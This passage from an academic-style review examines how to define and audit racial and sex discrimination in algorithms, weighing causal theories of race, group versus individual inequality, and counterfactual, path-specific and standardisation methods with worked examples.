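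They make the same claim about sex. People think of mathematics as a male subject, and more men apply to study it. Both facts are part of what sex means in our society. A researcher who asks how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of women and men applied to study mathematics is describing a society where sex means something else. The answer may not show whether Berkeley discriminated in our society.

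Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make an argument about what makes discrimination wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it doesn't compare with rejecting women, because attached earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and thought them unsuited to it, rejecting them would start to resemble sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the direct arrow from sex to admission in a causal diagram is troubling only because of the other arrows, and would lose its moral meaning if they were erased.

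Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is more convincing about what a category means than about what can be measured. A banknote has value only because of laws and habits, but anyone can test whether a vending machine accepts it without changing those laws and habits. Similarly, changing the name on one job application doesn't change what race means. The objection is stronger against large hypothetical changes, such as a country where Black and white families have the same wealth. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also give no method for deciding which features belong to a category. They allow that papal infallibility might not be part of being Catholic, and an auditor who accepted their general point would still not know whether living far from a clinic is part of race or an effect of it.

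The later paper *What is perceived when race is perceived* accepts that tests of discrimination are possible, but asks researchers who run them to state and defend two assumptions that usually go unmentioned, one about what race is and the other about what treatment is fair in light of it.

### Changing a signal instead of a person's race

Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that causal tests for discrimination misunderstand what race is. This objection does not depend on the practical impossibility of changing an applicant's race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that the best-known experiments never tried to change race. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, changed a signal of race by sending employers résumés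 with stereotypically Black or white names.

The researcher takes a signal S that reliably tracks a category C, changes S from the value it would have under one value of C to the value it would have under another, and checks whether an outcome Y changes. This works only if S conveys the right information about C. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Maurice and Jerome from their list of names because survey respondents did not perceive them as Black names, although birth records showed that Black parents chose them disproportionately often.

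Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. An original is worth far more than a near-perfect forgery only because of how people value art, so the value of authenticity is socially created. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original, but could list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Buyers would offer less because of what they believe about the painting, but being authentic is not the same as having a certificate of authenticity. Weinberger argues that race can likewise be a social creation without being identical to the names, accents and faces by which people detect it.

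The method works less well when there are many signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton's sex had not hurt her, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fairer test would have the male Clinton smile less, and perhaps stand and speak differently too. Weinberger concedes that once the list of things to adjust has no obvious end, the claim that sex caused the audience's reaction no longer has a clear meaning.

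Weinberger still thinks the law needs causal claims about race. American employers may generally reject someone out of simple dislike, so courts must be able to distinguish dislike from a reaction to race. This is a reason to want such claims to make sense, but it doesn't prove that they do. Weinberger also admits that the method can't separate race from class, because whoever chooses the signal has already decided where to draw the line between them. That is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to audit by neighbourhood deprivation.

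### Race as a summary of smaller differences

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that names and schooling may be part of race but try to keep causal tests. They attribute the difficulty with these tests to the habit of putting race and its parts in one graph. They instead use two graphs at different levels of detail and a rule, called an alignment, that translates one into the other.

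Their simplest example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model lists shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise. A coarser model has only red and blue, and the alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The coarse model is a good summary if changing the shade and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the colour. They call this causal consistency. The fact that nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade is no reason to doubt that redness makes the bird peck.

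For race, the detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and social position, and the alignment translates each combination into a race. Modularity now has to hold only inside each model. To ask what would happen if someone's race were different is to ask what would happen if enough of the details changed to make it different. A résumé experiment measures the effect of race if

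P(callback | race 1) − P(callback | race 2) = P(callback | résumé 1) − P(callback | résumé 2),

where each probability is the chance of a callback after the researcher sets the race or the résumé to that value.

The equation may well fail. Suppose that changing Greg to Jamal lowers an employer's callback rate by 3 points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 9. Both changes make it more likely that the applicant is Black, but they suggest very different effects of race. Part of the second drop might also reflect Harvard's prestige. An auditor would need to combine the two figures, which Mossé and colleagues say requires moral judgement as well as data. They leave open whether any alignment for race is even roughly consistent across settings. Their framework therefore turns part of a philosophical dispute into a testable question but does not answer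 it.

It also helps explain why people disagree about which features to hold fixed. In 2020 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether firing a man for being gay was sex discrimination. The majority compared him with a woman who had a male partner, who would have kept the job, and found discrimination. The dissenters preferred to compare him with a woman who had a female partner, who would also have been fired. Kohler-Hausmann raises a similar problem about an experiment that sends a man and a woman to an interview in identical dresses, because it compares a conventionally dressed woman with a man who is breaking a convention. Mossé and colleagues think a researcher may do this on purpose, to find out whether employers punish men who don't conform. A particular test can therefore have good reason to hold dress fixed even if dress is part of gender.

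They also distinguish two kinds of causal claim, using the example of Oona, a child whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. One can ask whether they would let her if she were an adult, or if society had different rules about childhood. Similarly, one can claim that a person would have fared better as a member of another race, or if race itself worked differently. The two-area example illustrates both claims. If doctors in each area catch the disease 10 points less often in group A, a member of group A would have done better as a member of group B at the same address. If there is no such penalty, changing the person's group but not their address makes no difference, but the 15-point gap would not exist if society had not steered group A into the poor area.

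### What this means for replacing a category

If living in the poor area is part of what it means to belong to group A, then an audit by area still examines one component of group membership, along with the members of group B who share it. Reweighting group A to match group B's mix of areas removes the gap, but only by replacing the actual group A, in which 80% of people live in the poor area, with a hypothetical one in which 30% do. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, an auditor can't take the gap's disappearance as proof that it had nothing to do with group membership.

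A redescription can still be useful if it points to something a health service can change, whatever philosophers decide about the nature of race. The abstraction framework suggests that a list of features is more informative than a racial label when the changes that would alter someone's race differ in their effect on an algorithm's decision, as in the case of Greg and Harvard. If all such changes had the same effect, the label would already carry all the relevant information.

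On Weinberger's view, the risk is instead that the auditor is no longer studying race. Race is distinct from its signals and its consequences, so an auditor who measures neighbourhoods instead of race may learn a great deal about neighbourhoods but miss an employer who treats applicants differently because of their names.

In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu also questions how much causes can help identify injustice. Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school, and asks who his white counterpart would be. It could be a white student at the same school with a 3.7, or with a 3.9 to allow for the school's racial gap in grades. Or it could be a white student at the mostly white school nearby with a 3.82, to allow for the national gap. The gaps are equally real, so the facts don't determine which one to use. Hu concludes that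 people first judge an outcome to be unjust and then draw a causal graph to match.

People revise their judgements about a disparity when they learn its cause. A diabetes screening policy that missed more White than Asian patients might look like neglect of White patients until one learns that more of them had risks near the screening threshold. But knowing the causes doesn't settle every case. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing algorithms that both track crime patterns and both burden some groups more than others. It argues that no leading theory of fairness, including the causal ones, fully explains why the two seem morally different.

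### Inequality across individuals or between groups

Public-health researchers have also debated whether to sort people into groups. In 1999 Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk, who worked at the World Health Organization (WHO), proposed measuring health inequality across individuals without first dividing them by class, education or race. They wanted to measure health expectancy, the number of years a person born today can expect to live in the equivalent of full health. In Boston Review, WHO researchers argued that anyone who sorts people by income before measuring has already assumed that income is the most important cause of the differences.

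Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000), in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, objected that this would leave researchers without a starting point for finding causes. A gap in mortality between people with more and less schooling does not prove that schooling is the cause, but it prompts researchers to ask how the two groups differ and why some people with little schooling stay healthy. A list of individuals with better and worse health does not prompt such questions. They also pointed out that Murray and colleagues were inconsistent in accepting comparisons between geographical areas, which also require choosing categories in advance. They warned that without regular figures on disadvantaged groups, governments easily overlook the people with the least political influence.

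Murray, Gakidou and Frenk answered that they did not want to abandon social research. They wanted a better measure of the inequality that needs explaining, which researchers could then use income or education to explain. If researchers measure only the gap between educational groups, they will never see the inequality unrelated to education, and so will never look for its causes.

Measuring health inequality across individuals can rank countries in the opposite order from measuring it between groups, as *A Problem with the Individual Approach in the WHO Health Inequality Measurement* illustrates. Suppose that country A has two ethnic groups of equal size, and that everyone in one group has a health expectancy of 60 years and everyone in the other has 70. In country B, half of each group has a health expectancy of 55 years and half has 75. The standard deviation across individuals is larger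 in B (10 years, compared with 5 in A), but the gap between the group averages is larger in A (10 years, compared with zero in B).

Measuring individuals is also difficult because nobody can observe one person's risk of dying, only whether that person dies. Researchers have to estimate risk from groups of similar people. The most striking figure in the Boston Review article, a 41.3-year range in life expectancy across US counties, comes from an analysis that sorted people by age, sex and race.

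WHO has used both approaches. According to *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*, an initiative from 1995 to 1998 aimed to reduce disparities between groups, while WHO researchers from 1998 to 2003 emphasised differences between individuals. In 2015, *Inequalities in health* cited a WHO recommendation to report health indicators by group.

Murray and colleagues' objection applies to mechanism variables as much as to race. An auditor who sorts people by neighbourhood deprivation has assumed that neighbourhoods matter and will miss differences within them, such as the 10-point penalty on group A.

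### Young on groups and structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young took up the same dispute in *Equality of Whom?* (2001) and defended comparing groups. Ranking individuals shows who is worst off, but not whether the cause is bad luck, a risky choice or an unjust institution. Luck and individual choices are less plausible explanations when a whole social group does worse than another in income, health, schooling and political influence at once. Such a pattern is a sign of structural injustice but not proof of it, and Young also wanted an account of how laws, markets and habits produce the pattern. Auditors who followed this advice would compare groups first and then look for mechanisms, which is the explanatory form of the proposal.

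Young borrowed the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage. Someone who inspects one wire at a time will not understand why the bird doesn't fly around it, because only the arrangement of the wires explains why the bird is trapped. An audit that tests mechanism variables one at a time can similarly miss their combined effect. Suppose a lender's algorithm lowers approval rates by 3 percentage points for applicants who speak a certain dialect, 3 for those from a certain neighbourhood and 3 for those who attended a certain kind of school, and an auditor tolerates any gap under 5. The algorithm passes all three checks, but if the penalties add up and mostly fall on the same Black applicants, a comparison by race would show a gap of nearly 9 points.

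*Justice and Politics* (2026) reads Young as treating groups as positions in a social structure rather than as identities, so they need not match census categories and might include tenants or people who depend on buses. This reading brings Young closer to the advocates of mechanism variables, but it also makes it harder to say which groups an auditor should compare. In *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, Kuchem (2020) criticizes Young's categories as arbitrary and inconsistent.

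A deeper objection is that inequality is bad for individuals, whatever group they belong to. The philosopher Larry Temkin treats equality as an individualistic notion in *Inequality*, and Eyal, in *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014), rejects the claim that only inequalities between social groups are unfair. In Country B, half the people lose 20 years of healthy life, and it would be strange to find nothing wrong there because both ethnic groups suffer equally. If the cause were lead pipes, Young could answer that the people who drink from those pipes share a structural position and are therefore a group. That is reasonable, but it means that researchers sometimes have to find the cause before they can identify the group.

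### Roemer on circumstances and effort

The economist John Roemer offers the strongest moral basis for mechanism variables. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), Roemer divides the causes of a person's success into circumstances, which the person can't control, and effort, which they can. People with the same circumstances form a type. Roemer compares people of different types who have tried equally hard, and counts any difference in their success as unequal opportunity.

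Comparing people's effort is difficult because circumstances also influence it. Pupils at a chaotic school may study less than pupils at a calm one, and it would be unfair to blame them for all of the difference. Roemer therefore ranks people by effort within their own type. If the median pupil studies four hours a week at the first school and eight at the second, those two pupils count as having made the same effort. Let v(t, p) be the outcome for people of type t at percentile p of effort. Opportunity is equal when v(t, p) is the same for every type at each percentile. Since no policy is likely to achieve that exactly, Roemer would take the outcome of the worst-off type at each percentile, average these outcomes, and choose the policy with the highest average.

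An auditor could apply Roemer's argument to a university that admits everyone who scores at least 65 on a test. If the median pupil scores 55 at an underfunded school and 70 at a well-funded one, the university rejects the pupil from the underfunded school and admits the other, although Roemer would say they worked equally hard. This objection applies whatever the pupils' race. It also applies to the members of group B in the poor area whom doctors diagnosed late.

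Roemer's theory also treats personal choice more carefully than the WHO researchers did. They counted the effects of smoking as part of health inequality, arguing that few people choose such risks with full information and that the truly voluntary part is small enough to ignore. Roemer would hold people partly responsible, but only in comparison with others of their type. In one example, the typical Black male steelworker has smoked for 30 years by age 60 and the typical white female professor for eight, and Roemer treats the two as equally responsible for their habits.

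Race and sex are among the circumstances in that example, and nobody chooses them. Roemer's theory therefore supports adding school funding or neighbourhood to an audit, but not removing race. Removing race could even do harm, because researchers can rarely observe effort and Roemer suggests inferring it from where a person's outcome ranks within their type. If an employer's algorithm deducts five points from every member of group A and the auditor has defined types by neighbourhood alone, members of group A will rank lower among their neighbours. The auditor will then wrongly attribute their lower rank to a lack of effort instead of the employer's prejudice.

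### Discrimination and socially salient groups

Roemer's theory is about how opportunities are distributed, and an unfair distribution isn't always discrimination. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), limits the concept of group discrimination to socially salient groups. A group is salient if people's perception of who belongs to it shapes their dealings with one another across a wide range of social settings, as is true of race, sex and religion but not of attached earlobes.

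Only some mechanism variables are socially salient. People notice skin tone and dialect in shops, schools and courtrooms, so an algorithm that penalises a dialect can discriminate in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense. Hardly anyone knows a stranger's score on a deprivation index or distance from the nearest clinic. An audit by those variables can reveal a serious injustice, but it would not by itself show discrimination against a salient group. A variable can become salient over time, as when a housing estate becomes so notorious that employers react to the address.

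Researchers already rely on something like salience when they choose what to test. Hu points out in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) that Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the names Greg and Jamal, but nobody has thought it worth comparing Katie and Claire. If discrimination were only an irrational reaction to an irrelevant trait, a preference for Claires over Katies would be just as interesting. Young's *Status Inequality and Social Groups* discusses a related argument by the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who read the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection as a concern with harm to a group's status, and not only as a rule that officials must ignore irrelevant traits.

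Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), disagrees that discrimination must involve a socially salient trait. He thinks a person can discriminate on the basis of any trait, however obscure, and that disrespect, a failure to give someone's interests or individuality their due weight, makes discrimination wrong in itself. On this view, an employer who rejects everyone from one postcode may wrong them even if nobody else cares where they live. But the wrong depends on how the employer regards those people. If the employer avoids the postcode because its residents are Black, an audit by postcode alone will not reveal that reason.

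Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong mainly because of the harm it does. Salience matters to that account because people who meet the same reaction everywhere have few ways to escape it. An auditor doesn't have to choose a single theory. *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, by the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau, describes three ways of failing to treat people as equals: subordinating them, restricting their freedom to deliberate about their lives, and denying them a basic good. Any one of them is enough to make discrimination wrong. An audit by area might be the best way to find people who lack a basic good such as medical care, but an auditor has to compare a group with others to show that a practice subordinates it.

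### When one mechanism replaces another

Even if auditors chose all the right variables, they would face another difficulty, because a disparity can persist while its causes change. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995), by the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, tries to explain why poorer people have had worse health in very different periods, although the diseases and risks have changed. When dirty water and crowded housing killed many people, the rich could avoid both. Sanitation and vaccines removed much of that danger, but richer people then gained more from new knowledge about smoking, diet and screening.

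Link and Phelan call socioeconomic status a fundamental cause because it affects many diseases through many risk factors, and because it gives people resources that help them whatever the current risks are, such as money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful connections. If a government blocks one route from wealth to health, wealthy people are well placed to benefit from the next. Phelan, Link and colleagues tested this in 2004 by comparing causes of death. They found that status mattered less for diseases that nobody knew how to prevent, as expected if resources protect people by helping them avoid risks. Braveman, Krieger and Lynch had similarly argued that social position often determines the more immediate causes of illness.

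Suppose an auditor finds that patients who live far from a clinic get late diagnoses, and the health service builds clinics until distance no longer delays diagnosis. The service then moves its bookings to a phone app, and people with flexible jobs and good phones take most of the early appointments. An audit that checked only distance would find no problem, even if the gap in late diagnoses between rich and poor patients, and perhaps between racial groups, had returned to its old size.

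This is a bigger problem for narrow variables than for broad ones. Distance to a clinic captures only one route, whereas income and neighbourhood deprivation are close to what Link and Phelan call the fundamental cause, so an audit by deprivation would probably still detect the new gap. Even so, deprivation is not a substitute for race. In 2015 Phelan and Link argued that racism is itself a fundamental cause of unequal health, partly because it lowers people's socioeconomic status and partly through other routes, such as segregation and stress, that affect Black Americans even when they have the same income as white Americans.

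A defender of mechanism variables can reply that auditors should update them, as doctors update their lists of risk factors. Between updates the list may be adequate, since new routes to the same disparity are less likely to emerge in an algorithm that stays the same for a year than in a society over a century. Knowing the current mechanism also helps people choose remedies that are hard to circumvent. Link and Phelan favoured measures that protect everyone regardless of resources. A health service that understood the booking problem, for example, could give every patient an appointment automatically.

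But auditors need a way to tell when the list is out of date. The simplest warning is a gap between demographic groups that the listed variables no longer explain, and auditors can see it only if they keep recording which group each person belongs to. A defender who accepts this can keep the additive and explanatory forms of the proposal but has to give up the radical one.

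## Causal methods that split a group gap by mechanism

An auditor must divide a gap between groups into parts to tell whether a list of mechanism variables still explains it. Computer scientists and epidemiologists have developed several methods for doing this. Some trace how group membership influences a decision through a causal graph, and others compare the groups after removing some other difference between them. These methods can all help explain a gap, but they all require group labels.

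### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave counterfactual fairness a formal definition that applies to each individual. Let A be the sensitive attribute (not group A of the two-area example), X everything else on the person's record, and Ŷ(a′) the prediction that the same person would have received as a member of group a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

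P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every record x, every pair of groups a and a′, and every possible prediction y.

Calculating the right-hand side requires a full causal model. The researcher first uses the person's record to estimate unmeasured background factors, such as temperament. Then the researcher changes the person's group, keeps the background factors fixed, and recalculates the prediction and every feature that group membership influences.

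Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer who predicts accidents from the colour of people's cars. Aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggression, plus 1 for members of that group. If two drivers both have a taste for red of 3, the one from the group has an aggression of 2 and the other has 3, but an insurer who knows only their taste for red charges them the same. To charge for aggression alone, the insurer has to know each driver's race and subtract the extra point for members of the group. The resulting premium is counterfactually fair, because changing a driver's race would change their taste for red but not the result of the subtraction.

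A predictor always meets the definition if it uses only variables that group membership does not influence, but real records contain few such variables. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex had affected those grades, as well as the students' earlier grades and admission-test scores. They therefore subtracted the estimated average effect of race and sex from the earlier grades and test scores, and made predictions from what was left. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables. Some of that difference may not be a real loss of accuracy, because they measured error against first-year grades that they assumed to be biased.

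Another version of their model assumes that every student has a hidden level of knowledge, with the same distribution in every group. If bad schools left some students knowing less, the assumption is false, and the model will overestimate what those students have learned. Data may never show the mistake because, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable.

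Rosenblatt (2022) doubts that these causal methods achieve much. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. On several datasets, two simple methods that preserve the ranking of people within each group beat three causal algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

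A later paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), disputes the equivalence. The first half of Rosenblatt's argument holds if group membership is statistically unrelated to the background factors, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that in the two-area example some shared history explains both which group people belong to and where they live, and that changing someone's group would not change where they live. A health service that offers an extra test only in the rich area would then be counterfactually fair, even though it would offer the test to 70% of group B and 20% of group A.

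### Allowing some paths and not others

Counterfactual fairness rules out every causal path from group membership to the decision. A medical school that followed it strictly could not simply reward applicants for knowing chemistry if unequal schooling had affected what they knew. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) proposed a narrower definition of discrimination that includes only the effect of group membership along certain paths of a causal graph, called a path-specific effect.

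*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with college admissions. In its causal graph, race affects pupils' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation for college and their scores on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the score. The college sees only race and the score. Its admissions committee might accept that opportunities affect preparation but object to them affecting scores in other ways, such as through paid coaching.

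To isolate the objectionable path, a researcher recalculates the score using the opportunities that the applicant would have had as a member of another race, but keeps the applicant's actual preparation. If Π is the set of objectionable paths, the decision D is fair when

E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

for every group a′. Here D(Π, a′) is the decision after race changes to a′ along those paths only, E is an average (in this case the chance of admission), and W is the set of features on which the committee compares people. If Π includes every path and W every recorded feature, the result is counterfactual fairness.

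Researchers repair models that fail this test in different ways. Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", a set of probabilities as close as possible to the real ones but with little or no effect along the objectionable paths. New applicants still come from the unfair world, so the researchers have to translate the applicants' records before making predictions, as *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) instead corrects the features downstream of the sensitive attribute on unfair paths. Removing the effect of coaching this way would mean adjusting test scores and leaving preparation unchanged.

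### Direct, indirect and spurious differences

Developers can use these definitions to work out what a fair decision would look like, but auditors more often want to know what caused an existing gap. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) offers a standard graph for this purpose, with four boxes: the sensitive attribute, the outcome, mediators and confounders. Mediators, such as education, are variables that the attribute may influence. Confounders, such as age, are not influenced by the attribute, but they are associated with it and affect the outcome. Arrows run from the attribute and the confounders to both the mediators and the outcome, and from the mediators to the outcome. A two-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders represents some unmeasured history that they share.

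The graph divides a gap between group 1 and group 0 into three parts. Let Y(1, M(0)) be the outcome for people whom the decision-maker treats as members of group 1, but whose mediators have the values they would have had in group 0. With P for the chance of a good outcome,

direct part = P(Y(1, M(0))) − P(Y(0)),

indirect part = P(Y(1)) − P(Y(1, M(0))).

The rest of the gap comes through the confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim call this part spurious, meaning only that the attribute did not cause it, so it can still be unjust.

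They apply this to Berkeley's admissions, using data with a 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates, which matches the six largest departments but not the whole university. In their simplified model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, and everyone else applies to arts departments, which admit 10%. No department favours men, but the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women, so the whole gap is indirect. If men and women had chosen departments in the same proportions, and every department had given men a 14-point advantage, the gap would have been just as large but entirely direct.

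Separating the mechanisms behind a gap matters because their effects can cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company where women outperform men by enough to merit one extra unit of pay, but a biased manager pays women one unit less than men for the same performance. Every woman earns exactly what she would have earned as a man, so her pay is counterfactually fair even though the manager is discriminating.

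The direct effect can average zero even when a firm discriminates. In another of their examples, a firm is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. If half the applicants are young, the two effects cancel out, and an auditor will find the discrimination only by looking at each age group separately.

It can be hard to decide whether a variable is a confounder or an effect of group membership. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder. Kusner and colleagues, in an example about policing, treat neighbourhood as an effect of race because segregation has influenced where people live. The choice matters for the health service that offers an extra test only in the rich area, because that policy is not counterfactually fair if group membership affects where people live.

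Plečko and Bareinboim therefore criticise counterfactual fairness for ignoring spurious effects, and mention redlining, the practice of refusing services to certain neighbourhoods. Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a researcher who protects an attribute should also protect its causes, so that the race of a person's mother counts as well as their own. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that researchers rarely have data on all the causes. An auditor who suspects redlining would do better to report the difference between neighbourhoods than to let the audit's conclusion depend on one arrow in a causal diagram.

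### Giving one group the other's neighbourhoods

Epidemiologists have a simpler method called standardisation, which doesn't require defining what it would mean to change someone's race. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014), Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested asking how much of a racial gap would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some other variable, such as income.

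In the version of the two-area example with a penalty, group A's early-diagnosis rate is 56%, which is 25 points below group B's. To standardise, an auditor keeps group A's rates in the poor and rich areas (50% and 80%) but gives it group B's area mix (30% poor and 70% rich):

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% = 71%.

Group A's rate rises by 15 points, so 15 of the 25 points run through area and the other 10 do not. If area is the only mediator and nothing confounds the comparison, the 15 points are also the indirect part of the gap and the 10 points are the direct part. People who see neighbourhood as part of race itself can accept this arithmetic and still regard all 25 points as racial.

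John Jackson and VanderWeele developed this approach in *Decomposition Analysis to Identify Intervention Targets for Reducing Disparities* (2018), which treats the first part as the reduction that an intervention might achieve. In the example, more than one intervention would remove the same 15 points. A government could help 500 members of group A move to the rich area, or it could bring care in the poor area up to the standard of the rich one, which would raise group A to 80% and group B to 90%. The second policy would also help the 300 members of group B in the poor area. The first might work less well than calculated, because clinics in the rich area would have 1,400 of these patients instead of 900.

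When the penalty varies between areas, the share of the gap attributed to area depends on which group's area mix is changed. Suppose doctors catch the disease 20 points less often in group A in the poor area, but treat both groups alike in the rich one. Group A's rates are then 40% and 90%, or 50% overall, and the gap is 31 points. Giving group A the area mix of group B raises its rate to 75%, so area seems to account for 25 points. Giving group B the area mix of group A lowers its rate from 81% to 66%, so area seems to account for 15. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because moving from the poor area to the rich one raises the rate more for group A. An auditor who publishes only one of these figures hides that choice from readers, and should at least publish the rates for each group in each area alongside it.

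### When the map is too coarse

The 10 points left over after standardisation may come from using too few areas rather than from doctors treating group A worse. In the table below, each of the two areas has a part near a clinic and a part far from one, and doctors treat both groups identically in every part.

| Where people live | Cases caught early, in both groups | Members of group A | Members of group B |
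|---|---|---|---|
| Poor area, far from a clinic | 45% | 600 | 75 |
| Poor area, near a clinic | 65% | 200 | 225 |
| Rich area, far from a clinic | 75% | 150 | 175 |
| Rich area, near a clinic | 95% | 50 | 525 |

An auditor who knows only whether people live in the poor or the rich area will calculate early-diagnosis rates of 50% in the poor area and 80% in the rich area for group A, and 60% and 90% for group B. These are the same figures as in the version with a penalty. Standardising by area leaves a 10-point gap that looks like an effect of group membership, but standardising by all four parts leaves no gap.

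Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. Jay Kaufman, Richard Cooper and Daniel McGee warned about it in *Socioeconomic Status and Health in Blacks and Whites* (1997), because many studies had adjusted for a rough measure of social position and attributed the remaining gap in health to race. Income has the same weakness as area. If researchers sort it into a few broad bands, one group may be poorer than the other within each band. Even precise income figures can mislead, because white American families typically have more wealth than Black families with the same income.

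A coarse measure can also hide discrimination. Suppose that in each area three quarters of group A lived near a clinic and three quarters of group B lived far from one. A 10-point penalty on group A would then leave both groups with rates of 50% in the poor area and 80% in the rich one. The auditor would see no gap within either area and attribute the whole gap to area. So the size of the remaining gap doesn't measure discrimination, which can be present even when that gap is zero. To learn more, the auditor needs finer location data or a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment that changes only what doctors know about a patient's group.

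### Causal fairness as a rule for decisions

Some researchers want developers to restrict their algorithms to decisions that satisfy causal definitions of fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that this usually leads to policies that nobody in a large class of decision-makers would want.

Their proof concerns a decision-maker with a limited number of places, such as a college. The people whose preferences count may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they must agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. The value they place on applicants must also vary smoothly, without large numbers of exact ties. Under these conditions, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that all of these people would prefer some other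 policy that needs no more places. "Almost every" here means that exceptions exist, but a population picked at random has zero probability of being one.

The same result applies to two definitions that compare admission rates among applicants who would have done equally well. A weaker definition requires only that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated be the same in each group. The result does not always apply to this definition, but it does in some common cases.

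In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, every causally fair policy that Nilforoshan and colleagues tested produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some alternative. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness and the best one that blocked only the path through coaching were both lotteries that gave every applicant the same chance regardless of their score.

Fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of people in the other group, weighted by how likely the applicant would have been to get each of those people's scores. For the applicant with the highest chance, this is possible only if everyone in the other group has that same chance. The remaining applicants' chances are also averages over that group, so they must be the same too, and the college has to admit by lottery. If the college also records age, and race does not affect age,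 it may admit people by age but must still ignore their scores.

This argument holds only if every score is possible for every applicant in the imagined world and the definition compares people who match on all recorded features. If belonging to a disadvantaged group lowered every member's score by exactly 50 points, the college could lower its cut-off for that group by 50 points and satisfy the definition without a lottery. Kusner and colleagues assumed a uniform effect of this kind when they subtracted an average effect of race and sex from students' scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such effects to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores by different amounts.

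The theorem is a good reason not to impose these definitions on decisions mechanically, but it does not justify returning to ordinary fairness metrics, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. It is also no objection to using path-specific effects to find out why a gap exists. The theorem compares policies only by their results, so someone who thinks it wrong to reject a pupil for lack of coaching may not change their mind on learning that a different policy would produce more graduates.

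The better policies are not a reason to drop demographic categories either. They generally set a separate cut-off for each group, so the college needs to know applicants' race both to make decisions and to check them.

### Three procedures and one census dataset

All these methods need a causal graph, or at least a decision about which variables are mediators and which are confounders. Causal-discovery software estimates the graph from data. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three well-known procedures on the same variables from the Adult census benchmark and got three very different graphs.

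The PC algorithm removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once other variables are held fixed, and it assumes that no hidden factor affects both. It found a direct arrow from sex to salary and indirect paths through marital status, type of employer and working hours. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) adds and removes arrows to improve a score for how well the graph fits the data. It also found a direct arrow from sex to salary, but no path from race to salary. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves many arrows without a definite direction. Of race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a fully directed path to salary in the FCI graph.

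GES found no path from race to income among the variables it had, which don't include inherited wealth or employers' prejudice. This doesn't show that race has no causal effect on income, though a researcher who ran only GES might report that. Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three graphs are equally believable. They did not check them against specialist knowledge of the labour market, which would probably rule out some of the arrows. Their demonstration still shows that an auditor can't run one procedure and treat its output as the causes of a gap.

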